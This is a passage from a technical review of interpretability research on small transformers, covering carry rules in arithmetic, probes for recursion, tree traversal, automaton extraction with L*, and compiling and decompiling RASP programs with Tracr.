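These models write the most significant digit first, so they have to work out every carry before they write anything. Quirke and colleagues found that the models sort each pair of digits into three classes. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less does not, and a sum of 9 is uncertain because whether it produces a carry depends on the digits to the right. In 555 + 448, the first two pairs sum to 9 and the last to 13. Going from left to right, the leading carry is still uncertain after the first two pairs, and the third pair confirms it, so the answer starts with 1. A sum of 9 in the rightmost column counts as no carry because there is no column to its right that could carry into it.

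Activation patching on four of the models supported this account. Changing only the carry that decides a digit flipped that digit and no other, while comparable changes that left the carry alone had no effect. In a five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with their average outputs. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48. They did not establish how the model selects the deciding digit pair, so this account is also incomplete, but the rule covers the hard cases that the successor models got wrong.

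A transformer of this size can therefore learn an exact carry rule, so Zhang and colleagues' models failed on all-ones inputs because of what they learned from their data, not because of a limit of the architecture. Success still depends on the task. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained models to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000 and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. The models were generally accurate, but less so with more operands. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained language models do arithmetic with heuristics tied to ranges of inputs and have no circuit devoted to carries.

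### Probes for the recursive condition

Recursion requires a pattern classifier that separates `X0 b` from `X1 b`, and Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to look for one. They averaged the encoder's output over all positions in a number, then trained one probe to predict whether the successor needs a recursive call and another to predict how many it needs.

| Model | Recursive call needed? | Number of calls |
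|---|---|---|
| Natural order, $C=1$ | 66% | 14% |
| Natural order, $C=0.1$ | 52% | 13% |
| Reverse order, $C=1$ | 56% | 13% |
| Reverse order, $C=0.1$ | 51% | 14% |

These accuracies are on test data. The probes did little better on their training data, scoring 62 to 68% on the first question and 20 to 22% on the second. Always answering "no calls" would be right about half the time on consecutive numbers, so the second probe's data must have been balanced across depths in some way.

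Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models do not implement recursion. The interventions support that conclusion, but the probes add little evidence for it. A model that computes successors correctly must treat `X0 b` and `X1 b` differently, because their successors differ. The information that distinguishes them must therefore be available somewhere in the model, and the low probe scores show only that it is hard to read from the average.

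Averaging over positions could easily hide whether a number needs a recursive call. For example, `X1 X0 O1` and `X0 X1 O1` represent five and six, respectively, with their digits in reverse order. They contain the same tokens and the same position codes, so their averages are identical before the first encoder layer, even though only five needs a recursive call. Later layers could make the averages differ, but the decoder doesn't require this because it can attend to individual positions. If the encoder marks a single position in a 17-token number, averaging shrinks the mark to a seventeenth of its size.

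Other results in the same papers suggest that individual positions do carry information. Zhang and colleagues plotted the encoder's vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar vectors close together, and the digits affected by the carry separated from the others. They also trained probes to predict the current recursion depth from single tokens. On test data, probes on the decoder's vectors scored 53 to 54% in the natural order and 32 to 37% in the reverse order. Probes on the encoder's vectors scored 23 to 25% in three of the four models, but 52% in the natural-order model with the lower learning rate. That 52% is an exception to the papers' conclusion that the encoder carries no such information.

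Per-token probes have worked well on a related task. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer models with four heads to predict which brackets may come next in a string. Probes on the vector at each token, even linear ones, recovered the number of open brackets with high accuracy. To check that the probes were not memorising, the researchers retrained them on random labels, and accuracy fell to about chance. The task is different, so this does not show that better probes would have found recursion in the successor models. Tiwari and colleagues also note that their probes give no causal evidence that the model uses the count.

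The reconstructed rules do not explain the classifier that finds $p$. In the natural order, finding $p$ means finding the last `X0` in the input, which is followed only by `X1`. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode assigns this task to a single encoder function that recognises "important positions". The interventions show what the decoder does with those positions, but not how the encoder finds them.

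### Tree traversal

The successor function makes at most one recursive call per step. A tree traversal makes two, one for each branch. Zhang and colleagues wrote each tree as a sequence with brackets, so that a tree with `a` at the top, `c` on the left and `t` on the right becomes:

```
a ( c LEAF LEAF ) ( t LEAF LEAF )
```

A preorder traversal lists the top value (the root), then the left branch, then the right, which gives `a c t`. An inorder traversal lists the root between its branches, which gives `c a t`. The models again had two layers and two heads, but a width of 256. The researchers trained them on 20,000 random trees of depth 5 and 6 and tested them on 1,000 trees with shapes absent from training.

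The models learned preorder traversal but failed completely at inorder. As the example shows, the input already lists the values in preorder, so a model can produce the answer with one rule: if the next input token is a value, copy it; otherwise, skip it. The attention maps fit this rule. In the first decoder layer, cross-attention spread over the values but not the brackets or leaves, and in the second it concentrated on the next value to copy. Inorder traversal has no such shortcut because the model has to hold back each root until it has output the whole left branch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this requires a stack or a larger network.

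To study a task the models could partly do, they also trained the models on reductions, which carry out only one, two or three steps of the recursive definition. The output wraps each unfinished branch in `UNROLL[ ... ]`. They divided the work into seven subtasks: starting a copy, reaching the middle of the left branch, finishing the left branch, inserting the root, inserting the `UNROLL` marker, resuming the copy, and ending the sequence. Some subtasks apply only to certain traversals.

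For each subtask, they used activation patching to find the important heads. They ran the model on an altered input, restored one head's activation from the unaltered input, and measured how much of the original score difference between the two answers came back. Cross-attention heads usually mattered most. The decoder's attention to its own output became more important later in the sequence and in deeper trees. Patching individual encoder heads had almost no effect.

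The encoder heads may still be important despite that last result, because Zhang and colleagues patched one head at a time and would have missed heads that matter only as a group. Quirke and colleagues found such a group in a six-digit model, where it delivered the borrow in subtraction. Patching the whole group flipped the answer digit every time, while patching any one head did almost nothing.

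For an inorder reduction of two steps, the 2024 extension gives a procedure that amounts to these rules:

```
if the output is empty                 then write UNROLL[
if inside the left branch              then copy the next token
if the left branch's bracket closes    then write ]
if ] has just closed the left branch   then write its root
if the root has just been written      then do the same on the right
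```

The model must skip a fixed number of opening brackets (two for a two-step reduction) to start copying in the right place. It finds the root with a cross-attention head that attends to the token just before the left branch's opening bracket. The model thus uses brackets to determine when to change operation. During an inorder reduction, one of the two first-layer heads attended to brackets and leaves further ahead while the other moved through the input in order.

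The model also used brackets in preorder reductions. Before it wrote the `UNROLL` marker, the important heads attended to the bracket before the relevant value, the next opening bracket, and the bracket that closes the whole unfinished part. Leaves had to appear only inside the marker, and when the model reached a leaf, heads attended to any earlier `UNROLL` in the output.

The procedure changed with depth. In a two-step reduction there is only one root to insert, and the model could take it from the start of the bracketed sequence. With three steps, it had to distinguish the root of the whole tree from the parents below it. Heads that read the model's own output then attended to the start and end of completed `UNROLL` phrases, which they did not do in the shallower case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learns a separate solution for each depth. Adding heads without changing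 the number of layers or the width raised accuracy, and they attribute this to heads specialising in brackets of different depths. That is plausible, but more heads might help for other reasons. Ablating single heads and checking whether each loss affects only one depth would test the explanation more directly.

The evidence for the traversal rules is also weaker than for binary successor. Patching identified which heads matter, but the claims about what those heads do rest mostly on attention maps. Nobody edited brackets to see whether the model would insert the wrong root, or used the rules to predict specific errors. Zhang and colleagues call the causal evidence suggestive and leave identifying the full circuit to later work.

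### How far down the rules reach

The 2024 extension found that one step of a recursive definition can be easy to learn even when the whole function is not. Zhang and colleagues added a symbol `S` to mark where the successor still has to be applied. Each step applies one line of the definition, for example by replacing `S X1` with `X0 S`. Models with one or two layers learned to do this with over 99% accuracy, including on sequences 18 to 20 tokens longer than any in training. Stacking one such layer per step would compute the whole successor, but only up to a recursion depth fixed by the number of layers. The paper also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have since been superseded. Neither could infer the successor rules from examples, and GPT-4's first-try accuracy on inorder traversal fell from 70% for trees of depth 3 to 15% at depth 6.

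A trained model can come close to using one layer per step. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer decoder with one head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given goal. The input listed the tree's edges in random order, and the model got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. It works backwards from the goal, using what the paper terms deduction heads. If the goal is 12 and the edges include 7→12 and 3→7, one head finds the edge ending in 12 and copies 7, and the head in the next layer finds the edge ending in 7 and copies 3. The first layer has to join the two ends of each edge, which leaves five layers to climb at most five edges.

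They tested this rule with causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If a head only writes the node three edges above the goal, then replacing its output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that position should change nothing. For paths of up to five edges, such replacements preserved close to 100% of the model's performance. This is a stronger test than the tree traversal ones because it checks what information a head supplies as well as whether the head matters.

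On longer paths, the model also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel, using token positions as working memory, and merges the resulting path segments. When that fails, it falls back on a heuristic that checks whether the current node's children are leaves. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes a related procedure for general graphs, in which each node's position stores the nodes reachable from it and successive layers merge these sets. In that paper's experiments, transformers learned to search in only some training runs.

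Depth also limits models that evaluate nested expressions. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained a GPT-2 model on true-or-false expressions with at most five operators, then varied the number of operators and the depth of nesting separately. At eight operators, accuracy was 66% for depth 4 and 53% for depth 7, where guessing gives 50%. The correlation with accuracy averaged −0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length. Each depth correlation comes from only three or four depths, so the exact figure means little, but the accuracies also show the contrast. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports the same contrast in small models trained on nested brackets, which handled longer strings at shallow depth but failed on deeper ones.

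He attributes the limit to the number of layers, arguing that each layer can resolve only one level. The correct value did become readable in later layers when the expression was deeper, which supports this. But models with four and eight layers differed by less than one percentage point at every depth up to 10. If layers were the limit, the eight-layer model should have handled deeper expressions. It seems more likely that both models learned rules that fit the depths in their training data, as the traversal models did.

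Some researchers get around the problem by putting the repetition in a loop outside the network, which then has to learn only the rule for a single step. One of them trained a model to locate the parts of an expression that are ready to evaluate and another to replace them with their values, and ran the pair in a loop. Accuracy then fell much less with depth. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) also uses repeated reduction, in a tiny transformer with a structure designed for the purpose. Training it from random initial values produced models that generalised perfectly to greater lengths.

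## Finite automata extracted by querying the model

The interventions on binary successor required access to the model's internals and a hypothesis about what to change. A researcher can also try to recover a complete program from behaviour alone, by choosing inputs and recording the model's outputs. The best-developed method produces a finite automaton.

### Automata and Moore machines

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states $Q$, an input alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta: Q\times\Sigma\to Q$, a start state $q_0$ and a set $F\subseteq Q$ of accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving from state $q$ to state $\delta(q,\sigma)$ when it reads $\sigma$, and accepts the string if it finishes in $F$. The strings it accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts it. For example, the strings of `a` and `b`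 with an even number of `a`s form a regular language. Its DFA has two states, even and odd. Reading `a` switches between them, and reading `b` leaves the state unchanged. The language of balanced brackets nested to unlimited depth is not regular, because a DFA would need a new state for every depth.

A Moore machine replaces $F$ with an output function $\gamma: Q\to\Gamma$, which gives every state a label from a finite set $\Gamma$. A DFA is the case with two labels, accept and reject. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the more general form because researchers train transformers on formal languages with several different tasks, and each task corresponds to a different labelling of the same states. Some models predict the automaton's current state, some predict whether the string so far is in the language, and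 others predict which symbols could come next.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm in which a learner infers an unknown automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposal is wrong.

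The learner cannot observe states directly, so it identifies them by which endings lead to acceptance. Two strings lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when adding the same ending to both always gives two accepted strings or two rejected ones. The learner keeps its evidence in an observation table $(S,E,T)$. $S$ holds strings that lead to the states found so far, and $E$ holds endings that might distinguish states. $T$ records whether $s\cdot e$ is in the language, for every $e$ in $E$ and every $s$ that is either in $S$ or a string in $S$ with one symbol added at the end. The learner provisionally treats strings with the same row of answers as leading to the same state.

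The table is closed if each one-symbol extension has the same row as some string in $S$, so that every transition leads to a known state. It is consistent if any two strings in $S$ with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is appended to both. Once both conditions hold, the learner proposes the automaton that the table defines.

For "an even number of `a`s", the learner starts with only the empty string $\varepsilon$ in both $S$ and $E$.

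| String | In the language? | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | yes | in $S$ | in $S$ |
| `a` | no | extension | in $S$ |
| `b` | yes | extension | extension |
| `aa` | yes | | extension |
| `ab` | no | | extension |

The first table is not closed, because the row for `a` is "no" and the only string in $S$ has the row "yes". The learner therefore moves `a` into $S$ and queries `aa` and `ab`. The row for `aa` matches that of $\varepsilon$ and the row for `ab` matches that of `a`, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, since the two strings in $S$ have different rows. The proposed automaton has two states; `a` switches between them and `b` leaves the state unchanged. The teacher confirms it, for a total of five membership queries and one equivalence query.

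That run needed no counterexample. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses a harder example, the language of strings with an even number of `a`s and an even number of `b`s, which requires four states. The first closed table again gives only two, because the learner merges `a` and `b`, which are both outside the language. The teacher might then return `ba`, which the proposed automaton wrongly accepts. Adding the ending `a` to $E$ separates the merged strings and gives a third state, since `aa` is in the language and `ba` is not. After a second counterexample, `abb`, the learner adds the ending `b` and finds the fourth.

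Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. L* chooses its own queries and finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in the number of states. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof of the algorithm. The guarantee requires a teacher that answers membership and equivalence queries correctly, but a neural network can answer only membership queries.

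### Recurrent networks as teachers

Researchers first applied L* to recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads one symbol at a time and updates a state vector with a fixed function, $h_t=g(h_{t-1},x_t)$, so it is an automaton with continuous states. Older extraction methods divided the space of state vectors into cells and treated each cell as a state. One method cut every dimension into equal intervals, which gives $2^{50}$ cells for a 50-dimensional vector even with only two intervals per dimension.

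Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network as the teacher for the L\* algorithm. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they compared the automaton proposed by L\* with a second one, built by dividing the network's state vectors into cells, starting with a single cell. When the two automata disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the network disagreed with the proposed automaton, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, the cells were too coarse and they split one. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but the method doesn't rule out that the two automata agree with each other while both differ from the network.

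The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven networks trained on the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages over 0 and 1. It also found errors in networks that had seemed correct. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method found within seconds that the network wrongly accepted `25.net`. Random sampling for up to 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied at the start.

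### Two ways of handling transformers

A transformer has no function $g$ that computes the next state from only the current state and the new symbol, because it computes each vector by attending to many positions. If two strings give an RNN the same state vector, the RNN will process any continuation of them identically. A transformer that gives two strings the same final vector may still give them different vectors after the same next symbol, because it can attend to the earlier positions where they differ. This undermines an equivalence check that treats cells of vectors as states, but it does not affect membership queries.

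In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained encoder-only transformers based on BERT to classify strings, then trained an RNN to imitate each one and applied Weiss and colleagues' method to the RNN. They call the RNN a deterministic continuous-state automaton. They trained it to give the same answers as the transformer and to finish each string with a state vector close to the transformer's own final vector. Without the second requirement, the automaton's agreement with the transformer fell from 97.3% to 92.6% on the Tomita 3 language.

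They tested 16 regular languages, using datasets of around a thousand strings, about half of them in the language. These are some of the results:

| Language | Transformer correct | RNN agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No `000` (Tomita 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Even 0s and even 1s (Tomita 5) | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
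| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The transformers learned 11 of the languages. For eight of these, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string, and for the other three it agreed on 95% to 99%. For the five languages the transformers failed to learn, agreement was 69% to 76% on four and 99.6% on the fifth, parity. Chance agreement of 50% is the wrong baseline for the 69% to 76% results, although Zhang, Wei and Sun consider them informative because they are well above it. Half the test strings were in the language, but a transformer that has not learned the language might accept three quarters of all the test strings, and an automaton that always accepts would then agree with it on 75%. A transformer that gives nearly every string the same answer would also explain the 99.6% for parity, but not how that automaton came from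 an RNN that agreed with the transformer only half the time.

Where learning was imperfect, the automata had about 30 states, while the correct ones typically have fewer than ten. Zhang, Wei and Sun take this as evidence that the transformers memorised sequences. But L* builds large automata from any teacher that makes irregular mistakes, and the teacher here was the RNN, which disagreed with the transformer about a third of the time on multiples of 3. Many of the extra states may therefore describe the RNN's errors.

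Adriaensen and Maene argue that the RNN is unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must compute, from the whole string, the state that the automaton would reach. They therefore divided up the vectors just before the transformer's output layer and applied the L* method directly. For each of seven languages, they trained three models with one layer and four heads on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. They also trained a second set of models only on strings in the language. The table gives the models' accuracy and the extracted machines' fidelity over the last ten positions of 100-symbol test strings.

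| Language | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, valid strings only | Fidelity, valid strings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Starts with 1 | 65% | 65% | 42% | 100% |
| Two-square grid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced to depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Parity | 46% | 50% | 47% | 52% |

In the grid language, the two symbols move a marker left or right along a row of squares, and a move past either end does nothing. With ordinary training, extraction returned the exact target machine for all three models in five of the languages, and for two of the three in each of the others.

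When the models were trained only on valid strings, the machines extracted for three of the languages were the target machines without their reject state. Most of these languages have such a state (Adriaensen and Maene call it a garbage state), which a string enters once no continuation can make it valid. For "all 1s", any 0 leads there. A model trained on valid strings also learns from their prefixes, but none of those prefixes passes through the reject state. For "all 1s", removing that state leaves a single state, so the extracted machine accepts everything. This machine describes the model perfectly, but the model is wrong at every position tested. Grids and parity have no reject state, and their results barely changed.

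A common measure called sequence accuracy can hide the same gap. It applies to models that predict which symbols may come next, and counts a string as accepted if the model allowed every symbol in it and then allowed it to end. For example, if valid strings have the form `0101…`, then `001` is invalid. A model that has learned the two-square grid, where a second 0 leaves the marker in place, will correctly disallow the second 0 but then continue as if it had not occurred, so it will allow the string to end after `001`. This mistake doesn't affect the score because the string already counts as rejected, and the model scores 100%. Adriaensen and Maene show this by argument and conclude that such a model has learned the wrong language. That seems right if the model's later predictions matter, but a program that stops at the first disallowed symbol would still recognise the right language.

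### What approximate equivalence queries miss

The parity results show that an extraction can return a simple machine that does not match the model. Two of the three extractions from the ordinarily trained models gave the correct two-state machine for parity, but the models were error-free only up to about 17 symbols on average, and the machines' fidelity to them was about 50% near the end of 100-symbol strings. Presumably the search explored only short strings, found no disagreement between machine and model, and stopped.

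*A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) notes that when the model is a black box, researchers replace equivalence queries with systematic tests. Random tests can provide a statistical guarantee known as probably approximately correct learning, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes as an alternative when no perfect teacher is available. If a proposed automaton disagrees with the model on more than 1% of strings from some distribution, 300 independent draws will miss every disagreement less than 5% of the time. But the guarantee covers only that distribution, and the 1% of strings on which the two may still disagree could include every string of an important kind, such as balanced strings, which random sampling rarely produces. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks trained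 on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, random testing produced automata that worked to nesting depths of 2 and 3, while their own method reached 8 for both.

The size of an extracted automaton also depends partly on when the researcher stops testing. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, won an extraction competition without using any activations. For one network, they extracted an 8-state automaton with 100% accuracy on the competition's data, but stronger tests led to one with 10 states. For another, they extracted an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002%, but stronger tests still found many counterexamples that made it grow substantially. They suspect that this network had learned a regular language imperfectly.

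### Language models and agents

A language model returns probabilities, so its automaton needs a probability distribution over next symbols at each state. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, extracted such automata from GPT-2. They treated two prefixes as the same state if GPT-2's next-symbol distributions fell into the same bands whenever the same continuation was added to both. A separate automaton limited which symbols GPT-2 could produce. They tested each proposed automaton with random walks through it instead of exact equivalence queries.

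In one test, GPT-2 wrote decimal numbers between 0 and 1 one digit at a time. Statistical tests on 10,000 samples found no significant difference between numbers from the extracted automaton and those from GPT-2. When the researchers allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, a coarse test again found no difference, but finer ones clearly did. In another test, the researchers compared which fields of study GPT-2 favoured after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in". For the man, the top two were medicine and engineering under one tokenizer setting and art and math under another. The settings differ only in whether the tokenizer adds a space before a word, so the automaton describes GPT-2 together with that choice. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) later defined when a language model counts as regular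 and gave an algorithm that recovers its automaton in that case.

Agents built from language models are harder to query. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a conversational agent does not answer membership and equivalence queries. *ATLAS* (2026) instead learns from recordings of an agent's actions during simulated computer break-ins. A language model sorts the actions into categories, and a learning algorithm fits a Markov chain (a set of states with probabilities for moving between them). This passive method cannot test what the agent would have done in situations missing from the recordings.

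### Shortcuts to automata

An automaton can match a transformer on every string without describing how the transformer works. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can reproduce $T$ steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. They call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than $T$ a shortcut. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly correct, unlike the copying model that always stopped after three letters.

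The general construction treats each input symbol as a function from states to states. Each layer combines neighbouring functions, doubling the number of symbols each one covers, so seven doublings are enough for 100 symbols ($2^7=128$). The intermediate results give the state that a stretch of input leads to from each possible starting state, so the model does not pass through the automaton's states in order.

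Many automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the 1s across the string and the MLP can determine whether the total is odd. Two layers are enough for a grid with any number of squares. Liu and colleagues also prove that a constant number of layers is enough for solvable automata, a large class built from counters and resettable memories. For the rest, depth must grow with the length of the string unless the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal, which most theorists doubt.

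Training also finds accurate shallow solutions. The researchers trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols, and the best runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton. For parity, the errors suggest that the model counts the 1s. Accuracy dropped on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, as expected if the MLP had learned which totals are odd only for totals common in training. The two-state automaton for parity can't show this weakness because it doesn't keep a count. Researchers have to look inside the network to find the count, and some have read programs for formal languages directly from the weights.

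Looking for the automaton's states in the activations helps only with the right controls. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the states were linearly separable in models that had learned two languages perfectly, but intermixed in a model with 98.3% accuracy on a third language. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, then grouped their activations into four clusters. When the visible symbols made the hidden state easy to infer, the transitions between clusters were close to the true ones, with an error of 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. However, the error for an untrained transformer was 0.120, so nearly all of this structure was present without training. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols were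 less informative.

The automaton is closer to the model's mechanism when the model writes down each state as it goes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to do this on automata with 60 states. Each new state depends on the previous state and the next input symbol, and 60 of the 3,600 possible pairs lead to any given state. Activation patching showed that the MLPs did most of the computation, and the researchers could assign 90% of the neurons in the last MLP layer to a particular new state. However, the training data included the state sequences, so the models didn't have to discover the automaton's steps from its final answers.

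## Transformers compiled from known programs

Researchers can compare an extracted automaton with a trained model's outputs, but they have no independent record of how the model works. To test an extraction method on a model whose workings they do know, they can write a program, translate it into transformer weights, and see whether the method recovers it. This requires a language whose operations a transformer can carry out and a compiler that turns programs in that language into weights.

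### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Its variables are sequences with one value for each input position. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions, counted from 0. Elementwise operations change each value without using values from other positions, as a transformer's MLP does. For example, on the input "hello", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

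Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` tests a condition on every pair of positions and records the results in a true-or-false matrix called a selector. For each row of the selector, `aggregate` averages the values of another sequence at the selected positions. If a row selects only one position, `aggregate` copies the value there. A program can reverse a word by selecting, for each position, the one equally far from the other end and copying its letter.

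A program that counts how often each letter occurs needs two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

The first line compares every letter with every other, and `selector_width` counts the matches in each row. On "hello", this gives:

| | h | e | l | l | o | `hist` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **e** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
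| **l** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **l** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **o** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Attention computes averages, so a program has to derive counts from an average. Suppose the input begins with an extra start token, and every position selects it along with its own matches. The program then averages a sequence that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. A position with $w$ matches gets $x = 1/(1+w)$, which is 1/2 for `h` and 1/3 for `l`. The elementwise operation $1/x - 1$ converts these to the counts, 1 and 2.

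RASP has no loops that depend on the input, and whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. This makes RASP much less permissive than abstract state machines, where a whole model can count as one basic function. But Weiss and colleagues put no real limit on elementwise operations, so a RASP program can still do a lot of computation inside a single one.

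A program's structure also shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. To test this, researchers trained four transformers of the predicted size on each of eight tasks. The best one for each task scored between 96% and 100%. But the attention maps clearly matched the program's selectors on only one task, counting letters with a start token, and partly matched on reversal. The sorting program needs two layers, but one-layer models averaged 99% on sorting. They seem to have counted how often each token occurred and worked out the sorted output from the counts. A RASP program shows one way a transformer could do a task, but a trained transformer of the same size may do it differently.

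### Compiling a program with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layout of heads and layers for a program but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. Its output is a decoder-only transformer without layer normalisation. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, follows the letter-counting program through the compiler, which works in six steps:

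1. Tracr turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation. Here `tokens` leads to `same`, which leads to `hist`.
2. It works out which values each variable could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. It translates each node separately, using hand-designed templates. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and a selector with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head. Counting with `selector_width` takes a head and an MLP.
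4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each one comes after everything it depends on. Independent pieces can share a layer.
5. It gives every variable its own entries in the residual stream, which no other variable ever uses. A variable with separate categories gets one entry per category, so `l` is a 1 in the entry for `l` and a 0 in the entries for the other letters. A numerical variable gets a single entry.
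6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled letter counter, the head gives a score of 1 to the start token and every matching letter, and 0 to the rest. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so at either `l`, the start token and the two `l`s share nearly all the attention equally. The value is 1 for the start token and 0 for the letters, so the head outputs 1/3. The MLP's neurons act as thresholds between the possible outputs, and its second matrix combines the neurons' activations so that only the entry for "2" remains on.

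A single attention head can't implement some RASP selectors. If a program selects positions that satisfy condition A or condition B, adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 to a position that satisfies both and 1 to a position that satisfies only one. After the scores are multiplied by 100, positions that satisfy both conditions take nearly all the attention, although all the selected positions should get equal weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from very restricted cases, no single head can combine two separate selectors in this way. Tracr therefore allows only selectors that compare two variables, and a programmer who needs more must first combine variables into pairs.

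### Recovering the program from the weights

Because Tracr uses fixed templates, it should be possible to write a decompiler that recognises and reverses each one. Baker decided against this because it would work only on Tracr's output. He instead trained a meta-model, a network that takes another network's weights as input, hoping the approach would carry over to trained transformers. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes related work in which Langosco (one of Baker's supervisors) and colleagues used meta-models to generate RASP code and to detect trojans (hidden backdoors) in image models.

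Baker generated several hundred thousand random programs of up to 15 operations, compiled them into transformers, and trained a GPT-2-style model with 774 million parameters to turn the weights back into code. On new programs, the model got 73% of tokens right but reproduced fewer than 0.5% of the programs completely. Even on the programs it was trained on, it reproduced only about 10% completely.

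Many of the errors involved elementwise operations, which are hard to separate once the compiler has put several of them into one MLP. Some of the original program text cannot be recovered. If a program adds 1 to a number and then doubles it, Tracr merges the two operations into a single lookup table, the same one it would build for $2(x+1)$. Decompiling this table into one line instead of two describes the network correctly, but counts as an error when the output is compared with the original text. In Baker's scoring, a missing line also shifts every later line out of place.

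Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, also checked whether the recovered program does the same thing as the original. They trained a decompiler on about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each paired with its compiled weights. It has the same kind of encoder-decoder design as Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and reads each weight matrix as one token. They tested it on 1,000 new programs, both by having it predict each token given the correct program up to that point and by having it write the whole program by itself.

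| | Given the correct program so far | Writing by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports exact reproduction of more than 30% of the programs and equivalent outputs for more than 70%, but these figures come from different columns. Only the second column applies to a network whose program is unknown. In that column, 26% of the programs were reproduced exactly and 73% had equivalent outputs.

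The share of networks whose procedure the decompiler recovered lies between those two numbers. Some mismatches are harmless. In one case, the decompiler wrote `x if x > 0 else 0` where the original had `abs(x)`, but `x` was a count, so it could never be negative. Other programs might produce the right outputs using a different procedure, as the one-layer sorting models did. Recompiling each recovered program and comparing the weights would help separate these cases.

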